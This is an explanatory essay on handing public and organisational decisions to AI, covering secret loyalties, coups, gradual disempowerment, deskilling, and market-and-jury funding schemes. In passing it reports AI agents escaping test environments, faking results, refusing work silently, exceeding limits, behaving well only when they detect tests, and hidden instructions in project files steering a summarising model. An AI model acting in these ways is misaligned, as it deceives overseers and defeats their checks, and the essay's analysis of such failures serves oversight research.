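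Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, which someone builds into a system so that it favours them while appearing to serve everyone. A secret loyalty would look to the ministry much like a misaligned aim that arose by accident, but it may be harder to find because the person who planted it can study the ministry's tests beforehand and make sure the system passes them.

A national coup of this kind would require AI that could replace nearly everyone whose cooperation matters, including people with guns. No publicly described system is close to being able to do this, and opponents of the coup would probably have AI too. A minister would need much less to misuse a single ministry in the same way, because an AI that does the work of the procurement office will apply whatever scoring weights the minister sets.

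The two dangers may also reinforce each other. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because he would have to trust the AI to do the work and couldn't easily use people to control it. This is an assertion in a comment, but the logic is hard to fault, since a coup leader who removed every official who might disobey him would also lose the people who might notice the AI disobeying him.

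But the defences can conflict. If the road governor turns out to have the wrong aims, the ministry needs someone who can change it quickly, but a minister with that power could also make it serve him. Requiring parliament's auditors to approve every change would make such abuse harder, but would also delay an honest repair. Whether the requirement is worth the delay depends on which is the greater risk, wrong aims in the software or abuse by the minister.

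### Human officials, narrow powers and repeated tests

Defenders of AI governors can rightly reply that human officials have the wrong aims too. The managers in Michigan and Australia had reason to welcome record recoveries, whether or not the debts were real. Private companies have the same problem, even without AI. The American bank Wells Fargo set such demanding sales targets that its staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may never have authorised.

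The reply is strong where the existing institution is bad. If contractors already bribe half the officials in a procurement office, an AI governor whose only fault is putting too much weight on the price of asphalt may be a clear improvement.

But the comparison assumes that whatever restrains a bad official would also restrain a bad system. At Wells Fargo, some employees told a newspaper what was happening. Staff disagreed about the targets because they had different consciences, and 1,000 copies of one model would be far less likely to disagree. Auditors also know what human dishonesty looks like, so they check whether an official has bought a house she can't afford. If an AI governor had learned to favour large firms, there would be no such purchase for them to find.

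Another reply is that the ministry could limit the governor's authority, for example by letting it award only small contracts, under published criteria and with no power over specifications. This would help a great deal and would entirely prevent the trick with narrow specifications.

It assumes that the limits cover total spending as well as each decision. Under a cap of $500,000 per award, 800 awards at the cap would still use up the ministry's whole budget. It also assumes that the system stays within its limits, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at that than OpenAI was willing to accept. A limit in the payment system therefore offers more protection than one in the governor's instructions, because the bank rejects any transfer above the cap. Finally, it assumes that the ministry keeps the powers narrow after three good years, even though widening them would save money and legislators can change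 any law that forbids this.

The best reply may be that a ministry can test a model far more often than it can test an official. In a weekend, it can have a model handle 10,000 imaginary tenders, some with a bribe on offer, which it couldn't ask of a new procurement officer before she starts work. It can also repeat the test after every update.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example of tests working as they should, because OpenAI found the problem before customers did and cancelled the planned launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed nearly two months later. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it with their internet access cut off.

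Tests are weaker evidence if the model behaves differently in them than it does in service. If a governor handles 10,000 test tenders without once steering an award improperly, the ministry can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.03%. But suppose the model recognises 95% of the tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only the 500 tests it mistook for real work are evidence of how it will act in office. The ministry can now be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.6%, which would allow up to six steered awards a year. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence of how it will behave in office.

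Tests also find only the problems their designers think to look for. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. GPT-6 Astra presumably passed it, yet the company tested specifically for silent refusals only after receiving complaints about the model's work. If an AI governor had learned to keep complaints down, the ministry using it could wait much longer for such a warning.

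The tester's independence also matters, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to accept a borderline result, though OpenAI did not do so with GPT-6.1. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A ministry that buys its governor from a vendor could require that access in the contract, and will have the most bargaining power before it first awards one.

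## How people could lose the ability to take decisions back

A ministry's bargaining power shrinks after it signs the contract, even if the AI road governor has exactly the aims the ministry intended. Officials can lose the ability to take a decision back through a series of sensible choices, without the system resisting anyone.

The ministry starts with 60 engineers who can judge a road tender. The governor judges routine contracts better than they do, so the ministry gives it those, and later the difficult ones too. Paying people for work they no longer do seems wasteful, so the ministry stops replacing engineers who leave. If a tenth leave each year, 35 remain after five years, 21 after ten and seven after 20.

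Suppose a new engineer needs four years of supervised practice, and an experienced one can train two people at a time. If the ministry changes its mind after ten years, its 21 engineers can train 42 more and restore a full team in four years. After 20 years, the remaining seven would need eight years, even if nobody else left. Once the last one retires, nobody in the ministry can train new engineers. These figures are optimistic, because the engineers who stay will have spent years watching the governor instead of judging tenders.

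Meanwhile, other people build on the governor's decisions. Banks lend to contractors it rates highly, contractors train their bidding software on its past awards, and a neighbouring region copies its price ceilings. The ministry approved none of this, but returning to human judgement would now disrupt all of it.

An official who proposed returning to human decision-making would have to ask for money for decisions that would be slower and, for some years, worse. She would probably lose the argument, and might deserve to if it were judged on any single year's figures. In practice the ministry could no longer switch the AI system off, although it would keep the legal right to do so.

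### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to a whole society. In their view, governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions need people's work and consent. They think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it.

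In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Firms make coffee because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by doing work firms need. If AI did that work, most people would lose their wages, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Firms and students who expect AI to replace a skill may also stop investing in it before AI can do so, which makes the replacement more likely.

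Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. The paper's partial example of what happens when governments need people less is "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to each other would remove that crude safeguard.

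People usually expect these three systems to correct one another, but each correction relies on the same human participation.

| | What people contribute now | How losing it weakens the other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | People have less money for campaigns, lawsuits and newspapers, so they have less influence over the state and culture |
| State | Taxes, military service and administration | Governments have less reason to protect workers from companies, or critics from censorship |
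| Culture | Writing, teaching and choosing what to believe | Voters and customers find it harder to see what has gone wrong and agree on a remedy |

A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend for income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it protects people's economic position by making them rely more on the government's goodwill.

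The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less and less say in what happens. In the extreme one, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, which the paper says could plausibly end in human extinction. The milder outcome follows fairly naturally from the argument. The extreme one also requires governments to let their own citizens, and presumably their own officials, go hungry in a very rich economy, and the paper gives much less detail about how that would happen.

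### Measured goals and automated firms

Two earlier accounts describe similar losses of control but give different causes. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a larger version of the road ministry's problem with cheap asphalt. Through trial and error, AI gets better at pursuing easily measured goals much faster than it does at pursuing others, so Christiano expects the measures to diverge from what people wanted. Police might lower complaints by suppressing them, and AI advisers might tell investors that their money is doing good when it isn't.

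The ministry could add durability to the governor's score, and Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. Eventually the economy becomes too complex for people to repair without AI, and the AI systems that help them also pursue something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for a time they really will be getting richer. He also describes a more sudden failure, in which systems with hidden aims stop cooperating once people can no longer recover. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and nobody carries it out.

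In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people would eventually be unable to undo this, because almost everyone doing anything would oppose undoing it, and most of them would be AIs.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, focuses on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story about software that helps managers run companies. Firms that automate more of their decisions close deals faster, so the others must follow or fall behind. Mostly automated firms in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people cheap goods and retire their staff on generous terms. Board members can't tell whether the firms still serve people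 or are just keeping them quiet. American courts don't help, since they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for basic needs.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, with banks that keep up instead of falling behind, and with DAOs as the traders, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would change little, because competition would push another company into its place. He therefore wants rules that reduce the pressure to automate, as well as better-behaved systems.

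The biggest disagreement is about what would happen if every AI system did what its owner intended. Christiano presents his scenarios as the most important problems if researchers fail to build such systems. Kulveit and colleagues say that building them would not be enough, because each owner could get what she asked for while people's combined influence shrank. All three accounts rely mainly on reasoning and imagined histories. Critch's story ends with firms using up drinking water and oxygen, which nobody can test by observing today's companies. The earlier steps, in which people lose skills and stop using their power to overrule a system, are easier to check.

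### What doctors lose

Medicine has some of the best evidence, because hospitals record what doctors find with and without AI. It also shows why people delegate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on AI and diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where an AI device helped doctors at every level of skill find more adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A hospital that bought the device on this evidence would be making a reasonable choice.

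Researchers at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. With samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be between about 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

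The doctors may not have caused the whole decline. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Trials usually show a large gain from AI, so either the doctors' own searching had weakened enough to cancel that gain, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The comparison can't show which, because it used different patients before and after the change.

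Another study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed one centre for three years and found no decline in detection without AI. Only half of the centre's examination rooms had AI during that time. If the doctors moved between the two kinds of room, they kept practising unaided, which might explain why the result differs from the Polish one. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but the arrangement is easy to copy.

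Skill loss would also distort later comparisons between AI and people. Yuichi Mori, senior author on the Polish study, suggested that doctors in earlier trials might already have become worse at working without AI because they used it so often. If so, those trials overstated AI's benefit. The road ministry could make the same mistake. If it compared its governor with engineers who hadn't judged a tender for six years, the governor's lead would grow even if the governor had not improved.

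*Ontological deskilling*, a paper about medical expertise, describes a likely way for a profession to lose skills. When software does the work, trainees get fewer chances to repeat a task and be corrected. The eventual loss may therefore be greater than the effect on current experts suggests, because the person who replaces an experienced surgeon may never learn to operate.

Being able to overrule a system also does little good if people judge badly when to do so. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors followed wrong advice from a model even though they had been trained in AI. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, hardly better than the 74% scored by those without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors apparently wasted good advice. A manager who saw only this result might decide to take doctors out of diagnosis.

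Sánchez found only one study that directly measured skill loss after exposure to AI, and concluded that the size and duration of such effects remain unknown. This is weak evidence for a claim about civilisation. Most of these studies also concern spotting things in images, and the skill of judging a tender may fade faster or more slowly. Institutions should still measure how well their people work unaided, even without knowing how fast skills fade.

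### Whether owners and voters would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people would still own the machines. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. Officials would also keep their formal powers. The author questions how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control when honest AI advisers could warn them. The author thinks that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

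Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay on the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, adds in an interview with Wiblin that kings once had absolute power but became figureheads. These examples show that owning the old sources of wealth may not secure a share of the new ones. But aristocrats and kings lost their power to other people, so the examples don't show that power could pass from humans to AI. A citizen who owns no shares in AI companies may lose power in either case.

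Competition between AI services could also protect people. If the road governor did poor work, the ministry could buy another one, and that threat would give the vendor a reason to do better. This works well for faults the buyer can see, such as frequent outages, but badly for asphalt that fails in six years, because a rival with the same fault will look just as good when the contract comes up for renewal.

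In Critch's story, competition also drives people out. How quickly that happens depends on how much keeping them holds a firm back. Suppose two equally large groups of firms earn the same return, but one reinvests 99% of it and the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. By the time the first group has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold, and its share of their combined wealth has fallen only from 50% to 41%. Looking after people is therefore cheap in a fast-growing economy, but waiting for them to make decisions may put a firm much further behind. If one firm needs a day for a manager to approve each deal and its rival needs a second, the slower firm could lose nearly every deal. Critch's argument is therefore much more convincing about human decisions than about human welfare.

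The critical notes also question the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. It could also help them take part in politics. A citizen with no time to read a 900-page budget could have an AI read it, explain how it would affect her town, and argue for her interests. Kulveit and colleagues don't dispute this potential, since they include such AI delegates among their own remedies.

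In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit, speaking only for himself, responds by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. The most capable systems will probably come from large companies or governments rather than from the citizen herself, and weaker AI may already have changed those institutions' goals. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, draws a related distinction between an AI that achieves its operator's goals and one that serves society. A recommendation system can be very good at holding users' attention, as its operator wants, while polarising the public. The citizen's AI delegate would need to work for her even when its supplier wanted the budget to pass.

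Kulveit also complains that critics keep assuming some other institution will solve the problem. Economists, for example, say the state will redistribute income, while people who study the state rely on democratic culture. His complaint is fair when a critic hasn't explained why the other institution would keep working. But it doesn't show that all these institutions would fail together, and states have sometimes restrained powerful companies that had a great deal of money to spend on politics.

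The critics also think that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the loss may damage the institutions people would use to respond. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that Kulveit and colleagues take too favourable a view of how well institutions serve people now. If it is right, people may already be less able to correct mistakes than either side assumes.

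A ministry that has lost its engineers can recover by borrowing some from a neighbouring country, but not if every ministry has bought the same AI governor and let its engineers go. Although *Gradual Disempowerment* is speculative as a forecast for humanity, it identifies a harm that each ministry would leave out when weighing its own decision.

### Signs that a delegation is still reversible

Even if the contract lets the ministry end the arrangement at any time, the ministry may not be able to get the roads built the following month. Three practical signs are better evidence of whether it could, and the ministry can test each of them while the governor is working well.

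| Sign | Test | Evidence that reversal has become hard |
|---|---|---|
| A trained human team remains | People decide a random sample of live cases every month without seeing the system's answer | They take far too long, or only those close to retirement can do it |
| Records permit cases to be decided again | An outsider takes 100 old decisions and decides them afresh from the files | The files hold a score but not the evidence behind it |
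| Another provider could take over | A rival system handles the same cases for a week each year | Only the current vendor can read the data, or the rival runs on the same underlying model |

The human team deserves the most attention because it takes the longest to replace. A ministry can buy another model in months, but training its engineers took four years. The team also has to decide real cases. If its members only approve the governor's awards, they don't practise making awards themselves, and the tests would be little evidence of whether they could manage without the governor.

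People need records to correct past decisions, because taking back authority doesn't undo them. Michigan could reverse tens of thousands of fraud findings because its staff could still review the case files. If the road governor kept only a final score for each bid, the ministry could switch it off but couldn't tell which contractors the governor had wronged. Even with good records, a firm that went bankrupt after losing an award won't reopen when an auditor finds the mistake.

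A second provider protects the ministry if its vendor raises prices or withdraws a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a ministry with no engineers can't take decisions back from AI, even if it has five AI governors to choose from, because it can replace any one of them but still needs at least one to operate.

Some jobs never had a human team to preserve. No group of people could rank every post on a large social network, or decide within a second whether to pause a market. For these jobs, the fallback has to be a simpler rule that people understand, such as showing the newest posts first or halting trade after a fixed fall in price. The operator can test it in the same way, by using it for a day and seeing what breaks. The test would also reveal people and institutions that the operator didn't know relied on the governor, such as banks that use its ratings to make loans.

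All this would be fairly cheap for the road ministry. If it kept 15 of its 60 engineers at $100,000 each and gave them a random quarter of the contracts, it would pay them $1.5 million a year, less than 0.4% of the resurfacing budget. In four years they could train 30 more engineers. But in any year when the governor does well, cutting those 15 posts will look like an easy saving, as cutting the other 45 did.

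## Keeping AI as a competitor under human judgment

The 15 engineers whose skills the road ministry maintains could also help it choose between AI systems. Suppose they decide 50 of the year's 1,000 tenders themselves. AI systems from several companies each submit decisions on all 1,000 before anyone knows which 50 the engineers will pick. The ministry then finds the system whose decisions on those 50 came closest to the engineers' and uses its decisions for the other 950. That system keeps its position only until a rival matches the engineers better.

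Vitalik Buterin described this kind of arrangement in a February 2025 essay, with AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. AI does most of the work, while people supply the aims and a small amount of careful judgement. DailyCoin's *Vitalik Buterin Challenges Prediction Markets to Join “Info Finance”* quotes an earlier version of his image, in which a market supplies the power and a trusted mechanism that doesn't run on money does the steering.

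Vitalik Buterin calls the broader approach info finance. Marginal Revolution quotes him explaining that a designer starts with a fact they want to know and builds a market to reveal it. He offered info finance as the alternative when he criticised AI governors in September 2025. According to CryptoSlate, developers would enter competing models, anyone could trigger a spot check, and a human jury assisted by language models would evaluate the result.

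### Betting on the consequences

One mechanism in the essay is futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Under futarchy, people vote on what they want, and betting markets determine how to get it.

Suppose the accounting-software fund is considering a version for phones, and its members vote to measure success by how many firms use the software a year from now. Traders can buy three contracts:

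- One pays $1 for every thousand firms if the fund builds the phone version, and nothing if it doesn't.
- One pays $1 for every thousand firms if the fund doesn't build it, and nothing if it does.
- One pays $1 if the fund builds it, so its price is an estimate of the probability.

If the prices are $4.80, $6.00 and $0.40, traders expect 4.80 / 0.40 = 12 thousand firms with the phone version and 6.00 / (1 − 0.40) = 10 thousand without it, so the fund builds it. AI systems can do most of the trading.

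But the phone version may not be the cause of the extra 2,000 firms. If traders think the fund will build it only in a year when donations are high, the 12,000 may reflect the donations. The fund could avoid this by deciding a few proposals by lottery and settling bets only on those, but few organisations would want to make large decisions that way.

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has used a form of futarchy since late 2023. For each proposal, people trade MetaDAO's token in two markets, one where trades count only if the proposal passes and one where they count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price over several days is sufficiently higher in the "pass" market. Early on, a trader who wanted to buy tokens cheaply from the treasury tried to push up the pass price. He failed because it would have cost him more than the discount was worth. This is what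 the theory predicts, but the defence works only when others are ready to trade against the manipulator.

MetaDAO's measure of success is also narrow. A token's price reflects what traders think is good for its holders, so a proposal could pass because it overcharges customers.

### From two answers to a whole budget

Futarchy needs an outcome that someone can measure later, and nobody will be able to measure how much of the fund's success came from its payroll tool. For questions like this, Buterin proposed distilled human judgment, in which a jury answers a small sample of the questions and the remaining answers come from the model that best fits the jury's.

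Suppose the fund has $100,000 to divide among a ledger, a payroll tool, a tax exporter and a chart library. Two AI models have already submitted complete budgets. Jurors compare only two pairs. They judge the ledger four times as valuable as the tax exporter, and the payroll tool twice as valuable as the chart library.

| | Jury | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger compared with tax exporter | 4 times | Equal | 4 times |
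| Payroll tool compared with chart library | 2 times | 2 times | Equal |
| Ledger | | $35,000 | $40,000 |
| Payroll tool | | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Tax exporter | | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Chart library | | $10,000 | $25,000 |

A simple way to score the models is to square the number of doublings between each answer and the jury's. Model X is two doublings off on the first pair and matches the jury on the second, so its penalty is 4. Model Y matches the jury on the first and is one doubling off on the second, so its penalty is 1. Model Y wins, and the fund pays out its budget.

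But a third model could give the ledger $16,000, the tax exporter $4,000, and the other two tools $40,000 each. Its penalty is also 1, because its ratios on the two tested pairs are the same as Model Y's. The jury never compared a tool in one pair with a tool in the other, so we can't tell from its answers which of these budgets is better. Asking the jury to compare the ledger with the payroll tool would help. To connect 98 projects, a jury must make at least 97 comparisons, and many more if jurors often disagree.

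Deep funding applies the method to software that depends on other software. A project receives its share, keeps the part that reflects its own work, and passes on the rest. If jurors judge the ledger 80% original, its makers keep $32,000 of their $40,000, and the other $8,000 goes to the two libraries they built on. If one library deserves three times as much credit as the other, it gets $6,000 and the other gets $2,000.

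Early deep funding rounds awarded prizes to the best models, which gave builders a reason to enter many different models and hope that one would win. A well-meaning participant apparently did something like this in the pilot, since the notes for an episode of the Greenpill Podcast mention a "White Hat Sybil attack", in which one person poses as many people to expose a weakness.

*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a change from a contest to a market, made partly to solve this problem. Extra entries now gain nothing unless the trader puts money behind them. If the price implies that the ledger deserves 40% of the budget and a trader's model estimates 50%, she can pay 40 cents for a token that will pay 50 cents if the jury agrees with her. She can also bet only on the projects she understands, instead of having to submit weights for all of them.

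### Trials with real grants

Gitcoin, which funds free software around the Ethereum blockchain, has run most of the trials. In early 2025 it asked model builders to predict the results of a $1.5 million grant round. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that builders submitted 11 models within a 36-hour window. The best model had an error score of 0.016 and the worst 0.034, compared with about 0.04 for guessing.

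The winning models relied mostly on facts such as how many people had contributed to a project and how much each had given in earlier rounds. Their success therefore shows that AI can predict which projects Gitcoin's process will fund, but it doesn't show that AI can identify which ones deserve funding. If donors neglect an important but dull software library, a model that predicts their donations accurately will also rank it low.

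The retrospective suggests keeping the winning model's budget in reserve in case fake accounts distort a vote. But it says nobody has worked out how organisers should choose between the two budgets, so they could pick the one that favours their friends.

A trial of deep funding itself followed in late 2025. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that experts made about 700 comparisons among 45 software projects. The organisers divided the money according to the model that won a contest with 30 entries. Traders also bet over $10,000 in a parallel market. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three lost a little. The organisers put up about $44,000 for people to trade against and got back about $38,000, so the market's information cost them about $6,000.

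The next round had $350,000 to distribute among 98 projects and their dependencies, and market prices were to set the shares. By the time of the organisers' update, traders had bet only $1,500. The winning model from the trial had set the starting prices, so wherever nobody trades, a single AI has in effect decided the funding.

Thin markets also make manipulation cheap. The organisers argue that a project that bids up its own share only creates a profit for traders who bet against it, but this depends on such traders existing. If the ledger's makers could spend $500 to push their originality score from 80% to 100%, and nobody traded against them, they would keep the extra $8,000 and come out $7,500 ahead.

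The organisers can make prices harder to move by supplying more money to trade against, but too much stops honest traders from correcting the starting prices. The cheap AI bettors that Buterin hopes for could make those corrections, but these trials haven't shown that they will.

Asterisk raises the possibility that only bettors use prediction markets. Deep funding partly addresses this because its prices determine who gets paid, but it still needs funders who will accept the result. One reader commented on Gitcoin's retrospective that they had seen no demand for simulated rounds. According to Live Bitcoin News, Buterin himself doubts the structure because it assumes broad agreement to put money into a single mechanism, which he thinks does not fit crypto governance today.

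### The people at the wheel

All of this depends on the jury. Allan Niemerg, who built the software that jurors used in the $350,000 round, studied the earlier answers and reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. Two jurors answering at random would disagree 50% of the time. Jurors agreed more often when the projects differed more, reaching 89% agreement on a set of only 28 such pairs. But dividing a budget among leading projects depends mostly on close comparisons.

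Jurors also exaggerated. When they compared two projects, their median answer was that one was five times as valuable as the other, but the values that best fit all their answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated a programming language 999 times as valuable as a coding tool, which helped give the language about a quarter of the funding. Niemerg couldn't tell whether the juror had meant to do that.

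Finding jurors was harder than designing the software. Buterin shared the public launch with his followers, but only about 20 people completed the whole process. Niemerg recommends that each project provide one juror before it can receive money. These jurors would know the software well, but each would have an interest in the result.

Yeung and colleagues hope that the market will correct for the jury's faults. A trader doesn't know which jurors will serve, so she should bet on what a typical jury would say, which removes much of the random variation but not the bias. If w is a project's true share and b is the average amount by which jurors overrate it, informed traders will push the price to w + b. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities so that traders can't anticipate b. This would work for the quirks of individual jurors, but if most Ethereum developers share a bias,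 traders can learn it from the published answers of earlier juries.

A small group also decides which of the jurors' answers count. In the $350,000 round, it had three members, two of them from a guild with projects competing for the money. The organisers also added their own project to the list by hand. Nothing suggests that anyone abused this position, and the organisers called the panel a stopgap and asked for a better design. Still, an attacker may find it easier to influence three people than a whole market.

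Finally, the jurors now rely on AI. Niemerg's software gave them a summary of each project and a suggested answer, and jurors liked the summaries more than any other feature. But GPT-4o-mini wrote those summaries partly from a file the project supplied, and hidden instructions often fooled that model in the peer-review test. A project could hide an instruction in its file and influence human jurors who never see it.

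The suggested answers came from a model that Niemerg had told to disagree less than 10% of the time with weights designed by the winner of Gitcoin's 2025 prediction contest. If jurors rely on these suggestions, models similar to the one that produced them will look accurate.

Project maintainers started with a table of weights that AI had already filled in for the software each project depends on, and corrected perhaps four to seven entries. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* includes an entrant who had those same AI weights to work from, along with jury answers for only three projects. The jury is supposed to catch mistakes that the models share, but it therefore starts from some of the same material as the entrants.

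Another entrant, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, fitted 45 scores to 374 of the jurors' comparisons without using any information about the projects. This is a sensible way to average a jury's opinions, but it can't extend them to projects the jury never saw, which is what the AI was meant to do.

### How large a deposit has to be

Some entrants will cheat if it pays. Yeung and colleagues expect paid jury checks to be rare, because the possibility of a check should deter manipulation. Whether it does depends on three numbers. Suppose a false answer gains its author G if nobody checks it, and costs her a deposit S if somebody does, which happens with probability q. Her average profit from cheating is (1 − q) × G − q × S, so cheating does not pay when

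q × S > (1 − q) × G.

If the jury checks 1% of answers and a false one is worth $10,000, the deposit must exceed $990,000.

| Chance of a check | Deposit needed to deter a $10,000 fraud |
|---|---|
| 1% | $990,000 |
| 10% | $90,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 90% | $1,111 |

Large deposits also penalise honest entrants. At an interest rate of 5% a year, tying up $990,000 for two weeks costs about $1,900. If the jury checks 1% of answers and wrongly rejects one in ten of the true ones it checks, an honest entrant loses an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × $990,000 = $990 on each answer she submits. Jurors who disagree as often as Gitcoin's could easily be that unreliable. Few people could afford the deposit and these losses, so the market would have few competitors left.

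Checks have to be more frequent where fraud is likely. Buterin's older *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* discusses a version of this problem in removing spam from social media. In its design, people bet on whether a moderator would reject a post, and the moderator looks at perhaps fewer than one post in 10,000. At that rate, deterring a lie worth even $1 by random checks alone takes a deposit of nearly $10,000. The chance of a check can therefore rise with the amount bet, which directs the moderator to the posts where people disagree most.

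The fund could also withhold payment for a whole batch of answers until the checks are finished. Suppose it cancels the batch and keeps the deposit if it finds one false answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being checked, an entrant who submits 100 false answers at $10,000 each has only about a 37% chance of escaping detection. A deposit of about $580,000 is then enough to deter her from trying to steal $1 million, but deterring a single false answer worth $10,000 still requires a deposit of $990,000. Rare random checks therefore protect better against habitual cheating than against a single fraud by an otherwise honest entrant.

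In the same post, Buterin recommended the scheme only for obvious spam and scams. For more subjective questions, he wanted a vote to measure the community's opinion rather than its guess about what a moderator would think. The question in deep funding is highly subjective, so his warning seems to apply to it. Its defenders can reply that no community will form an opinion on thousands of software libraries.

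### Humans only for contested cases

Another way to save human attention is to involve people only when somebody objects. Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024) quotes Buterin's proposal for handling disputes in several rounds. AI systems would take part in the early rounds, and humans would respond only after both sides had repeatedly raised the stakes and committed large amounts of money.

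A reply to his post on social media describes a simple version. Suppose someone bets $1 that the contractor's export tool works. Anyone who disagrees can reverse the decision by betting $2, the next person can restore it with $4, and so on. If nobody responds, the last answer stands and its supporters share the other side's money. Once a bet passes $1,000, a randomly chosen human judge decides the case for a fee of $100. That takes 11 bets, by which point the two sides have bet a total of $2,047.

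Most cases would never reach a judge, because an AI system that expects the judge to rule against it has no reason to keep betting. If other systems read every claim and object to the false ones, a false claim might have a 90% chance of reaching a judge even though only 1% of all claims do. The deposit needed to deter a $10,000 fraud would then be $1,111, compared with $990,000 if judges checked 1% of claims at random.

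But if all the AI systems make the same mistake, nobody objects and no human sees the case. The entrants could also agree not to challenge each other. A single outsider could profit by breaking up such an agreement, if she has access to the evidence and expects the judge to decide the case correctly.

Doubling the stakes also favours rich parties. A contractor with a valid claim and $500 to spare can't match an opponent who is willing to raise the stakes to $1,000. Outsiders could fund her side for a share of the winnings, but they will do so only if they can assess her claim.

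The humans who make the final judgment may also have interests of their own. The prediction market Polymarket sends disputed results to a network called UMA, where anyone who holds its tokens can vote. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that a small group of large holders often determines the result. In March 2025, one contract paid out as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although no deal existed yet. One holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

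Replacing these voters with AI wouldn't solve this, because the voters would still own the tokens. A jury of randomly chosen people who hold no bets would be harder to capture, but somebody would have to verify that they are separate people and pay them to read the file.

### Agents that vote for their owners

In February 2026 Buterin proposed using AI differently, by giving each member of a DAO a personal agent that votes for her. The agent would learn from her writing and stated preferences. According to Traders Union, the agent would handle routine votes and return important or ambiguous ones to her. Members who hand their votes to a human delegate effectively lose ongoing influence, and Buterin thought agents could let them keep it.

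He also suggested agents that summarise public debates and markets that reward good proposals. For confidential matters such as pay, secure computing methods could let members contribute to a decision without revealing the private information behind it.

Suppose a DAO votes on 2,000 proposals a year, and an agent votes for its owner on all but the 2% it refers to her. She has 40 proposals to read, which is manageable. If the agent misjudges her views on 1% of the rest, it casts about 20 votes a year that she would have cast differently. That may still represent her better than not voting at all. These errors also do little harm if other people's agents err in different directions, because many of the errors cancel out.

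The agents' errors don't cancel out if many members use the same model. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 members oppose a proposal and 400 support it. The proposal's author tests different wordings on a popular model until he finds one that makes the model vote yes. If a fifth of the opponents use that model, 120 votes switch and the proposal passes 520 to 480. The agents may not refer the decision to their owners either, because an agent misled by the wording won't rate its vote as uncertain.

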